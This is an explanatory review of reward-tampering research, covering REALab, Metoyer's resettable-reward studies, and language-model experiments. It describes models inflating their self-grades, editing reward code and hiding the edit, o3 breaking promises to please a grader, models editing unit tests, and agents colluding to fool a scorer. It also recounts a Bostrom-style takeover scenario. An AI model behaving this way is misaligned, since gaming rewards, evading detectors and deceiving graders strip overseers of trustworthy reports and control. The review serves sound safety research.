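Metoyer trained agents with PPO for 2 million steps, with 20 runs per setting, and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes at the end of training. The DoorKey settings differed in how fast the needs grew and in whether PPO used advantage normalisation, which rescales PPO's scores for its actions so that they have the same spread in each small batch.

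| Task | Growth per step | Normalisation | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey, the reset cut the number of solved runs from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80. The effect is far too large to be due to chance, and it appeared in both tasks.

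The nine unsolved runs without the reset, at a growth rate of 1/40, failed differently. Those agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again to relieve the grasp need, which Metoyer calls farming. This is reward gaming, not tampering, because the agent receives the reward for each pick-up unaltered. It is also a poor strategy because the other two needs fill up in the meantime. At a growth rate of 1/20, the farming agents' relief averaged between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode. DoorKey agents farmed only with normalisation on, and KeyCorridor agents farmed briefly and then stopped.

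The agents with the reset did not settle on any routine. In the four DoorKey settings, the median entropy of their policies, a measure of randomness, was between 1.84 and 1.94, compared with 1.95 for choosing among the seven actions at random. They picked up the key in at least 73% of episodes but opened the door in no more than 17%, and most episodes ran almost to the time limit. When Metoyer replayed their final policies, the agents collected 93–96% of the maximum possible relief.

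### Failing at the observed reward

REALab's ordinary reward learner successfully learned from the wrong signal, carrying blocks around because that earned about 300 times the normal observed return. In DoorKey, the agents that could reset their internal reward earned a discounted total of about 0.7, although at least 1.46 was available on every layout. A designer who inspected only the best policy for this reward would therefore not have predicted their behavior.

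Forbes and colleagues rewrite an added reward so that it provably leaves the set of best policies unchanged. In their DoorKey tests, this kept agents from settling on a worse policy, but those agents could not reset the reward signal. Metoyer's results suggest that such a guarantee may not be enough when agents can reset the signal, because they may never get near the best policy.

Metoyer offers an untested explanation. An agent that acts at random presses "done" on about one step in seven, or 91 times in a full DoorKey episode. Its needs never build up, so it collects nearly all the available relief before it has learned anything. The presses also remove the guidance the reward was meant to give. Picking up the key gives a reward of about 0.25 at the start of an episode but only 0.01 if the agent pressed the reset 16 steps earlier. Most of what the agent can still learn from the needs is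 when to press. These small rewards come constantly, while the reward for reaching the goal is rare. Metoyer suspects that in a normalised batch the small rewards set the scale against which PPO weighs the occasional success.

The training logs fit the first part of this account. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents with the reset reached the goal at some point, half of them within about 27,000 steps. Metoyer had predicted that at least a fifth of the agents that later failed would first partly learn the task, but only 7 of 77 did. The rest apparently reached the goal by luck and did not learn from it.

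The part about normalisation is harder to check because, with normalisation off, agents with the reset failed but so did agents trained on the task reward alone, which solved DoorKey in 0 of 20 runs. With normalisation on, agents trained on the task reward alone solved it in 11 of 20 runs, and adding the resettable needs cut this to 1 of 20. The reset therefore did more than cancel the help from the needs in those runs, since agents did better with no internal reward.

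Metoyer used one learning algorithm, PPO, and kept almost all settings the same apart from normalisation. PPO's objective includes a small bonus for randomness. Metoyer's agents stayed nearly random, so this bonus is the most obvious setting to change, but Metoyer never varied it. Çağatan and Zhao did vary such a bonus when they trained language models on text gridworlds, and it did not fix their agents' failures. However, those models had committed to a strategy too early, whereas Metoyer's agents hardly committed to one.

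### Charging for each press

Metoyer then subtracted a cost from the reward for every press, in DoorKey with a growth rate of 1/160 and normalisation on.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Steps with a press (median) | Episode length (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 |

In value iteration on a smaller grid, the best policy stopped pressing when the penalty per press reached 0.0114. Even with no penalty, the reset added only 0.012 to the best policy's return. At a penalty of 0.01, the best policy still pressed once at the start and then solved the task, but PPO kept pressing and usually failed.

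The agents' behaviour changed somewhere between costs of 0.01 and 0.1. The computed threshold falls in this range, but the range is wide and Metoyer tested no costs within it, so the match is loose. The small grid also left out the explore need. In the full task, the first press relieves three needs instead of two, so the true threshold may be higher.

Metoyer had expected a penalty of 0.1 to fail, with 17 of 20 agents still pressing at least once per episode and only 3 solving the task. Instead, 7 agents pressed that often, and all 20 solved the task.

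A rough calculation suggests why a penalty of 0.1 per press was enough. An agent that fails the task and lets all its needs fill up ends with a drive of 3, so its relief is 0.75 − 3 = −2.25. Pressing at random avoids this loss and earns close to 0.75, but the penalty for 91 presses totals about 0.9 at 0.01 per press and about 9 at 0.1 per press. For a failing agent, frequent pressing is therefore better than not pressing at the lower penalty, but much worse at the higher one. The higher penalty gives the agent a strong reason to stop pressing long before it has learned the task. Once it stops, its needs can guide it again.

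With a penalty of 0.1 per press, the agents still learned more slowly than without a reset. The remedy also depends on penalizing every press, which is easy here because the simulator registers each one. The penalty in REALab relied on a detector that the agent learned to evade.

### Why press counts misled

Metoyer pre-registered the studies, writing down the predictions, tests and scoring rules before training the agents. Under one rule, an agent counted as a "tamperer" if it averaged at least one press per episode and a "looper" if it averaged more than five. All 80 DoorKey runs with the reset received both labels.

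A random agent would also earn both labels, so they mostly measured episode length and are weaker evidence that the agents had learned to tamper than they appear. They also made it impossible to confirm Metoyer's prediction that there would be more loopers with normalisation on, because every agent was a looper either way.

Metoyer therefore switched to measuring the share of late-training steps on which the agent pressed "done". A random agent would press it on 14.3% of steps.

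| Growth per step | Normalisation | With the reset | When "done" does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | on | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/160 | off | 9.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/40 | on | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/40 | off | 18.9% | 1.9% |

The agents pressed less often than a random agent when needs grew slowly and more often when needs grew fast. In the second row, the rate was almost the same as when the action did nothing. Metoyer concludes that it is safer not to claim that PPO learned to tamper. PPO failed to learn the task, its policy stayed close to random, and its press rate varied with how fast the needs grew.

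The rule for farming had the same flaw. It counted more than five repeated pick-ups or door movements in an episode as farming, and agents that had learned nothing exceeded that limit by wandering for 640 steps. Metoyer narrowed the rule and stopped using it as evidence about agents with the reset.

The first study tested 23 hypotheses, and 9 failed. Metoyer expected needs that refill to push agents to hurry, but the agents learned no faster than when each need gave reward only once. Another hypothesis was that farming takes hold because agents discover it before they find the goal. Starting some agents in the goal room early in training should then have reduced farming, but 10 of 20 agents farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without the head start. Metoyer also predicted that farming would spread to KeyCorridor, but it did not.

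Readers have to trust Metoyer's word that the first study's predictions came before its results, because the files had no public timestamp. The second study fixed this with a public commit.

### A reward found by search

Metoyer had designed the first reward by hand. A reward chosen for how well agents learn from it might be less fragile, so in the second study Metoyer used a computer search to find one. Each candidate reward had four needs, tied to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. Each need had a weight, an amount of relief and a refill rate, so twelve numbers described a candidate. One search drew candidates at random, and the other used CMA-ES, which repeatedly samples new candidates near the best ones so far. Together the searches took 1,560 training runs on two tasks, and no run included a working reset.

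Metoyer scored each candidate by its learning-curve area, the average success rate over training, which is high only if the agent learns both quickly and well. On a harder version of KeyCorridor that the search had never used, agents trained with the reward that CMA-ES selected reached an area of 0.457, compared with 0.004 for agents trained on the task reward alone. The hand-designed reward did better, at 0.768, but on that task it specifically rewards picking up a key and opening the locked door.

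Before testing the selected reward with a reset, Metoyer calculated that pressing the reset on the first step would yield a reward of 0.64. Because this was positive, Metoyer registered a prediction that learning would collapse. In DoorKey, the area fell from 0.829 without the reset to 0.136 with it. Agents trained on the task reward alone had reached 0.286, though in separate runs. The agents with the reset received an average reward of 0.637 per episode from their needs, nearly the maximum of 0.640.

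This second collapse also makes it unlikely that a programming fault caused the first. In the first study, the event-detection code missed door movements during the first episode of each parallel simulation, and missed pick-ups and door movements on an episode's last step. Metoyer corrected both faults before the second study.

The selected reward was especially easy to spoil because only its need for new views refills, while the other three give reward once per episode. A single press therefore removes the rewards for the key and the door for the rest of the episode. A random agent presses within about seven steps on average, usually before it reaches the key.

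The search could have chosen negative weights, under which a reset at the start would have reduced the agent's reward. But candidates with positive weights on picking things up and opening doors tended to score much higher, so the search favoured rewards that also make a reset attractive. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits, such as a reset, in the tasks used to select rewards. A collapse like this one would then lower a candidate's score, but only for exploits that someone had thought to include.

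## Language-model agents that can reach their own reward

Metoyer's agents learned about the reset only by pressing it. A language model has been trained on a large amount of text before it enters a testbed, so it may already recognise a bucket, a grade or a file of reward code. Experimenters can therefore test it without first training it there, whereas testing an untrained REALab agent would be pointless.

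In these tests, the model reads a text description of the situation and writes its action, which may be a direction, an answer or a command to a computer. The reward device can be a tile on a board drawn in characters, a number the model writes, or a file. If researchers don't train the model in the testbed, no learning algorithm there can give it an incentive to tamper, so the result reflects habits it already has. If they do train it, the algorithm learns from a signal the model can change, as in REALab.

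### A bucket drawn in characters

Çağatan and Zhao turned the boards of *AI Safety Gridworlds* into grids of characters and gave them to four language models. At each step, the model saw the current board and its last four observations and actions, wrote some reasoning, and chose one of four moves. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps, with no training. The table shows their scores on the tomato-watering task, in which a bucket makes every plant look watered.

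| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 | 9.85 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 | 7.08 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 | 4.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 | 0 |

The two scores in this task can differ only if the agent spends time in the bucket, so three of the models must have done so, and in terms of behaviour they tampered with their reward. Qwen3-235B-Instruct apparently never entered the bucket. The models with larger differences between the scores also had lower hidden scores, as expected if time in the bucket is time away from the plants.

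It is much less clear that they were trying to. The prompt did not mention a goal, a reward or the tomatoes, and the models never saw their scores. A model that has to guess the board's purpose might mistake the bucket for its destination. Çağatan and Zhao found a similar mistake in another task, which tests whether an agent resists being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned the best hidden score there, but its reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect. When the tile shut it down, it concluded that it must have picked the item up.

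A model might also have guessed correctly that it should water the plants and then mistaken the bucket for a sprinkler, a confusion Leike and colleagues pointed out in the original task. One cannot tell from the scores whether a model made this mistake or used a deliberate trick.

Çağatan and Zhao withheld the goal partly so that models would not recognise the benchmark and imitate safe behaviour. To check whether withholding it caused the failures, they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without that instruction. They conclude that missing instructions are not the main problem.

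This check is weak evidence about the tomatoes, because nothing corrupts the reward in the boat race and Qwen3-235B-Instruct was the one model that had stayed out of the bucket. The gain of 31 points from a single instruction also suggests that withholding the goal matters a lot. A more direct test would be to tell the models to keep the plants watered, then compare their visits to the bucket with their visits to an identical tile that has no effect. A model that stood on both equally often would not be going to the bucket to make the plants look watered.

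Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to maximise observed reward, but did not use the tomato task. In the boat race, the two largest models learned to shuttle back and forth over one arrow tile, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. In a second task, the models learned to take a shortcut that reduces their reward only when a supervisor is present. Both behaviours are reward gaming rather than tampering. In the other two tasks, the observed and hidden rewards are the same by design.

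The runs therefore don't show whether training would lead a language model to use the bucket. Çağatan and Zhao think their models failed because they were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once and then stopped looking for others. If so, the outcome in the tomato environment may depend on whether a model gets more reward early on from watering the plants or from using the bucket.

### A model that grades its own work

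A language model that grades itself can tamper with its reward without interfering with a sensor. Africa and Ting define a task action as one that changes what the agent observes only by changing the state of the world, and tampering as an action that changes the observation directly. Self-grading is the extreme case because the model writes the observation itself, and their proof implies that such a model will inflate its grades.

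They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. An external score served as the true reward. For the summaries, this was ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions.

| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward |
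|---|---|---|
| Control | no | the external score |
| Honest | yes | the external score |
| Selfgrade | yes | the model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same prompts and differ only in the source of the reward. If grades are higher under Selfgrade, the model's control over its reward is the likely cause.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score ended at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average external score. Inflation on summaries was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest, so more than half of it was present even when the grade did not affect the reward. The remaining 0.37 reflects both higher grades and worse summaries.

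On film reviews, inflation under Selfgrade was about 0.20, and under Honest it was close to zero or negative on both reviews and arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed top grade is more attractive when the task is ambiguous. But a grade cannot exceed 1, so inflation cannot exceed 1 minus the external score. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can inflate its grades by at most 0.2, while one with an external score of 0.05 can inflate them by up to 0.95. The differences between tasks may therefore mostly reflect how much room for inflation each task leaves.

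The 0.55 under Honest may also overstate the models' overconfidence, because ROUGE measures shared wording. A good one-sentence summary can share few words with the reference and score 0.2, and a model that grades it 0.75 may be judging something other than wording.

Under Selfgrade, the answers could get worse because the training algorithm reinforces the answer and the grade together. It reinforces a poor summary with a top grade as much as a good summary with the same grade.

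Llama mostly abandoned its tasks under Selfgrade, but Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting think that sufficiently capable models may treat the task and the grade as separate sources of reward that add up. That seems unlikely here, because a correct answer earned no extra reward. Mistral could probably do single-digit sums before training, and 500 rounds of training did not remove the skill.

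Ignoring the grade works like a secure reward channel, and it removed most of the inflation where answers were clearly right or wrong. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for more capable models, which might inflate their grades to influence whether people deploy them, even if the grades never affect their reward.

### Editing the reward file

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested whether a model that had learned to cheat in small ways would go on to edit its own reward code. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, first echoing the user's political views and later altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it access to what they presented as its own training code, including a function that computed its reward, but never trained it in this setting.

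The model edited the reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 1 in 730. In 7 of these it also hid the edit by getting past a test meant to detect changes. A model trained only to be helpful made no such edits in 100,000 trials. Training away the early flattery lowered the rate substantially, but not to zero. Standard harmlessness training made no significant difference.

Readers of the published transcripts disputed what the 45 cases meant. The reward function returned −10 whatever the model did, and the model's only instruction was to find out how many training episodes had taken place. In many transcripts it decided that the constant −10 was a bug, replaced it and told the user. One reader examined 25 cases and judged that 14 seemed malign in intent, but only 6 were clearly malign and hidden from the user. On those figures, the rate would fall to between 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 3,000.

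The researchers replied that a model asked for a count should not rewrite the reward function and its test, whatever its reasons. They later added a note that several of the 7 cover-ups came from confusion during an honest attempt at the task. The lack of edits in 100,000 trials without the earlier training still shows that this training caused the edits, but it doesn't show that the model made them to get more reward.

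A more basic weakness of the setting as a tampering testbed is that no learning algorithm read the file. The researchers had told the model that its reward came from a preference model, a separate network that scores answers, but the file did not use one. Pushing a block in REALab changes what the agent learns next, whereas editing this file had no effect on learning. The experiment therefore measured only how inclined the model was to rewrite something labelled as its reward.

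If the file were connected to the reward, even a small inclination to edit it could matter a great deal. At a rate of 1 in 730, a million training episodes would include about 1,400 edits. The algorithm would then reinforce editing, much as it probably reinforced accidental knocks in REALab.

Anthropic's researchers also helped the model by telling it that it was in training and giving it a private scratchpad for planning. They made no claims about models in everyday use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats the result as weak positive evidence. It argues that models evidently can behave this way, and that the main uncertainty is whether they would do so under natural conditions.

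Later results on that question differ. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit produced cheating less readily than the researchers expected. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they trained tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to another, whereas the GPT-OSS models carry it over much more readily. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation worked together on ways to fool or tamper with the automated scorer.

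### Whether training teaches a model to please its grader

REALab's ordinary reward learner only had to repeat movements that had led to high readings, which required no concept of reward. A language model might learn a more general lesson in training, that a grader scores its work and that it should do whatever the grader will score highly. Researchers call this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model would have a reason to look for a reward file, so it would not have to find one by chance.

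Reward-seeking is hard to detect while the grader rewards the right things, because a reward-seeker and a model that wants to help its users behave identically. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told them apart by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader prefers one coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, and the researchers measured how much more often a style appeared when the grader was said to prefer it.

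The documents have to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with someone else's. If they described only the grader's preference for a certain style, a helpful model might infer that users like it too and adopt it for the users' sake.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots from the reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' preference for the grader over users or leadership grew during the run. When the documents set users against leadership, the models' preference between the two changed comparatively little.

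The next test concerns honesty instead of coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

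The late model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. It broke promises about as often before reading any documents, so the 87% does not show that the documents taught it to break them. Its behaviour changed when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. On the early snapshot, both sets of documents pushed the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, perhaps because they made promises more prominent in general.

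The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly before the method worked reliably, so a failure to find reward-seeking in another model would be hard to interpret. Two other findings are consistent with this evidence, however. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a scenario was graded or overseen as this kind of training went on. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* found that a model increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions.

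These results also weaken one objection to Anthropic's 2024 experiment, which is that the researchers had to tell the model it was in training. Højmark and colleagues report that training snapshots of several frontier models now reason about their graders without special prompting.

Breaking a promise to please a grader is not tampering, because the grader's verdict still reaches the model unaltered. Some o3 snapshots came closer to tampering by opening or searching for the grading script, in up to a third of samples on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. Reading the script does not change it, but a model has to find the script before it can change it.

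The study's closest example of tampering involves two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained on coding tasks. Unit tests, small programs that check whether code works, determined the reward, and both models learned to edit the test files. In one comparison of coding styles, the preference for the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to edit its tests. For Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so these models seem to have acquired a more general tendency to favour what graders reward.

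It is unclear how much of the rise comes from tampering. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version from before Redwood's training, and the o3 results suggest that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking by itself. A third version, trained on the same tasks with test files it could not edit, would separate the two effects, much as the non-embedded agent does in REALab.

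## What decides whether tampering is found, and what a clean result proves

A language model can search for the file that sets its reward, but an agent in REALab learns by trial and error, so it has to disturb a register by accident, probably several times, before training reinforces the movement. How often these accidents happen depends on how the experimenters arrange the room. If an experiment finds no tampering, it may be because the training method gives no incentive to tamper, or because the agent never came across the opportunity.

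### Distance, coupling and duration

Kumar and colleagues list several conditions that make tampering more or less likely, including how much a single action can do. Suppose an untrained agent chooses at random among four small movements and needs ten particular movements in a row to reach a block and push it. Its chance of doing so on any one attempt is about one in a million. If its actions are instead instructions to a lower-level controller, and one instruction in twenty happens to move the block from the same position, the chance is 5%.

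Another condition is coupling, meaning how much the task itself requires the agent to interact with the source of its feedback. An assistant has to talk to the person who rates it, and learning to predict that person's reactions, which it does to do its job, would also help it influence them. It will also influence them without trying, since some of its ordinary recommendations will be political and some of those polarising. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an assistant that enlarges the text on a user's screen and so makes parts of the satisfaction survey easier to miss. An agent is much less likely to influence its supervisors by accident when its task only involves moving objects.

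How long the corruption lasts affects how much the agent gains from it. A register's offset block falsifies one reading, while its base block falsifies readings for the rest of the episode. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* examines agents that rewrite their own harness, the code that surrounds a language model and runs its tools and checks. Each new version inherits the edited code, so one falsified check can last much longer, and later edits can add to the damage. Kumar and colleagues point out that large, lasting changes are the most attractive to an agent but may also be the easiest for designers to foresee and block.

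| Setting | How the agent tampers | Does the task already involve this? | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALab, offset block | walks to the block and moves it | no | one reading |
| REALab, base block | walks to the block and moves it | no | rest of the episode |
| Camera Dropbox | pushes a box in front of the camera | yes, the task is to push a box | while the box stays there |
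| Metoyer's reset | takes one action, from anywhere | no | until the needs build up again |
| Self-improving agents | edit their own harness | yes, they improve by editing it | across later versions |

The timing of feedback also matters. An agent that learns only from old recordings cannot alter them. Kumar and colleagues expect that real systems will alternate between acting, collecting data and learning, which brings back the opportunity to tamper, but with a delay. For example, an assistant retrained every month on the previous month's ratings could still benefit from having changed its users.

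### How REALab's designers tuned the difficulty

In REALab, an agent can collect every apple without noticing the registers or learning that they move. When the registers were too far from the apples, the agents did not explore enough to discover tampering. Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the difficulty in several experiments by placing the registers closer to the apples or further away.

It was reasonable for the researchers to adjust the room's layout until tampering was discoverable, because an experiment on incentives shows nothing if no agent finds the opportunity to tamper. The ordinary reward learner tampered in 78% of episodes in that room. This is good evidence that the algorithm tampers once it has found out how, but it is not an estimate of how often such an agent would tamper in a room that nobody had adjusted.

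Kumar and colleagues don't report the distances they tried or the tampering rates at the positions they rejected, so it is unclear how quickly the rate falls with distance. It could fall abruptly. If an agent trains for 10,000 episodes and accidentally knocks the register once in 1,000 episodes, it gets about ten chances to learn from the result. If it does so once in 100,000 episodes, there is about a 90% chance that it never touches the register. The same algorithm could then tamper in most episodes in one room and in almost none in another where the register is farther away.

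Comparisons between training methods in the same room are more reliable, but the layout affects them too. Moving the registers a little further from the apples should make a myopic approval agent look better but make little difference to the ordinary reward learner, which crosses the room to reach the registers. Moving them far away would probably make both look safe.

One useful control is to check that the same kind of learner tampers in the same room without the remedy. Uesato and colleagues' test of decoupling passes this check in Unlock Door but not in Seek-Avoid, where the approval agents hardly tampered even without decoupling.

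### Testbeds where the exploit is easy to find

Metoyer's agents can always reset with one press, so distance doesn't keep them from finding the reset. But Metoyer trained them from scratch with the reset available, so the results don't show what an agent would do if it learned the task first and discovered the reset later.

The order in which an agent finds rewarding strategies could strongly affect whether it tampers. Çağatan and Zhao's language models stuck with the first rewarding strategy they found, and prompts to explore, longer histories and finer credit assignment did not fix this. An agent that happened to settle on the intended task first might ignore an exploit for the same reason, so its clean result would depend on luck.

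*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives a language model a simulated file system with planted exploits, such as a hidden file containing the correct answer or source code with a bug. In games between two models, it plants a file containing both models' instructions, which a model could read or edit. Hidden code automatically flags any use of the planted material. Most of these exploits don't alter the reward signal, but a tampering testbed could use the same method. It would reliably detect the use of planted exploits but miss any others. The measured tampering rate would also depend on how conspicuous the planted files were.

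The opposite design has no exploit. Metoyer's search for a good reward, for example, could not show that the selected reward would fail badly once agents could reset their needs.

### What REALab leaves out

Kumar and colleagues describe REALab as preliminary. Among the limits they name is that a two-block register holds only a single number, although they suggest that a visual display could carry more. Ideally, an agent asking for advice about an action would also send its observation through a register, but observations were too large, so the experimenters passed them directly to the feedback provider. The agent therefore could not corrupt the description of the situation it was asking about.

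The register also allows few kinds of corruption, which probably makes decoupled approval look more robust than it is. The method is known to be weak against corruption that favours questions about the tampering action itself, and the two-block register can hardly produce that. The decoupled agent's 6% tampering rate is therefore evidence about how the method handles easier kinds of corruption.

A REALab agent cannot change its own source code or internal activations. Kumar and colleagues considered this a good compromise between realism and the compute required. This choice was easier to defend in 2020, before researchers were auditing agents that edit their own harnesses.

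### Botworld, where the agent's program is part of the world

Botworld, the 2014 platform that inspired much of REALab's design, puts the agent's program inside the world as well. Soares and Fallenstein built it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which released it as a technical report that is also a working program in Haskell (MIRI, 2014). The world is a grid whose squares can hold robots and items. Each robot contains a simple computer whose registers hold the robot's program, memory and next command. A robot can inspect another robot's registers, take it apart, or use the parts to build a new robot with a different program. Kumar and colleagues note that Botworld differs from REALab in that everything in Botworld is a register.

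A testbed that puts the agent's program inside the environment can pose problems that REALab, which keeps the program outside, cannot. In one example, a robot inspects another robot's program and rewards it only if the program is "do nothing ever". A robot that works out that it should stand still, and then does so, gets no reward because its program is different.

Botworld is much less useful for studying training. Its robots run hand-written programs, and the platform has no built-in learning signal for them to corrupt. A player's score depends on which items the robots in their home square hold when the game ends. *Exploring Botworld*, a post that accompanied version 1.1, says the platform is for reasoning about AI designs, usually by imagining a complicated agent in a simple game, and that there were no plans to make it more than an explanatory tool. The games in that version include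 a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, in which two robots must attack together to win the larger prize.

*Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents* proposes a successor to Botworld, which it calls useful but pretty complex. It recommends something closer to Core War, a game in which programs share one memory and try to crash each other. The proposal still leaves the agent's designer outside the world and marks where each agent starts, so a boundary between agent and environment remains.

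### REALab as a unit test

Kumar and colleagues propose REALab as a unit test for tampering, like the tests programmers use to check one part of a program before relying on it. They argue that avoiding tampering is no harder in REALab than in the real world. If so, a training method that fails in REALab is likely to fail elsewhere, and developers should be extremely wary of deploying it. A method that passes may still fail outside REALab, where the problem is harder. They therefore call the test valid but incomplete, and they admit that their judgement of the relative difficulty is subjective.

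The REALab paper compares how defences would fare in REALab and in real systems. Tampering is easier to detect in REALab because there are only so many ways to move a block, even though the agent can push one without touching it directly. Feedback is also easier to isolate, because the agent designer can put registers in less accessible places or have the feedback provider check several of them for tampering. A real system often has to interact with its supervisors, so its designers cannot simply put them out of reach.

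The claim that a clean result proves little is well supported. The tampering detector seemed accurate until REALab's agent learned to evade it, and a real agent would have far more ways to do so. A less obvious example is REALab's imitation learner, which could in theory jam its register at a constant value, so that the demonstrator always seemed to choose the same action and was trivial to copy. Kumar and colleagues never saw this happen, but they say it is unclear whether the learning algorithm would encourage it. The agent may have had no incentive to jam the register, or it may never have discovered how.

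A more serious gap concerns agents that behave well until tampering becomes worthwhile. REALab's registers are within reach from the start of training, so the test cannot show what an agent would do if it first gained the opportunity later. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example from Nick Bostrom, in which an AI system runs a company and earns good ratings from its owners for some time. It then takes control of the automated tools the owners rely on and ignores their commands, while its observed rewards stay high. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues thought such behaviour required systems very different from those available. It looks less remote since METR found AI agents working together in 2026 to fool an automated scorer.

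The claim that failing is a warning depends more on the deployment, because it assumes that the real system's feedback is at least as exposed as a block on the floor. An ordinary reward learner fails badly in REALab, but that is no reason to avoid using one in a robot that works far from the computers that calculate its reward.

The size of the possible corruption also matters, because a REALab register has no natural maximum. In the earlier example, working has an approval of 3 and tampering has 1, and the chance of a corrupted reading is 10% for working and 60% for tampering. An agent learned to tamper there when corruption added 5 to any score. If the scale instead stopped at 4 and corruption always produced the top score, working would average 3.1 and tampering 2.8, and the same algorithm would not learn to tamper. A developer whose feedback has a low ceiling could therefore see a failure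 in REALab that would not recur in deployment.

A reward ceiling is not a reliable defence, since Metoyer's agents failed their task even when their internal reward was capped. A failure in REALab is best treated as a reason to look for a comparable weakness in the intended deployment and to work out how much an agent could gain from it.

Some failures may also come from the test itself, as the imitation agents' losses from displaced registers probably did.

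Developers could also adjust a method until it passes in one room. Kumar and colleagues describe a stricter procedure that would make this harder. The environment designer supplies a class of tasks, and the agent can learn which one it faces only from its feedback. If the registers' positions also varied across the class, a low tampering rate would be less likely to depend on one convenient layout.

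### Which testbeds other researchers can run

DeepMind does not seem to have released REALab, which Kumar and colleagues built on one of the company's internal simulators. Neither of the two 2020 papers mentions a public version, and no other published study appears to have used it. Researchers could still recreate the setup in any simulator that lets them add physical objects, by removing the reward channel, choosing a feedback function and adding registers. But they would have to choose their own register positions, so their tampering rates would not be comparable with REALab's.

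The code for Camera Dropbox is public, and *MONA* presents it as a reference implementation for both exact calculation and policy-gradient training. Heath repackaged it as an ordinary Python project that is easier to install than the original release. Heath's package adds a harder version with more boxes and a longer time limit, and includes five interchangeable ways of producing approval, from a perfect overseer to trained classifiers. Repeated runs can differ even with the same random seed.

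Metoyer published the code and data for both reset studies, with commands that regenerate the tables and figures. In the second study, runs with the same seed could differ between types of processor, so anyone repeating the experiments should compare averages over many runs.

Copies of the code for MIRI's *Botworld* are still available. The setup notes describe a short installation with Haskell's standard tools and an example game to try first.

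None of these public testbeds stores the reward in objects that obey a general physics engine. Researchers outside DeepMind would have to build the room themselves to repeat REALab's main experiment, in which nobody scripts the ways of tampering.
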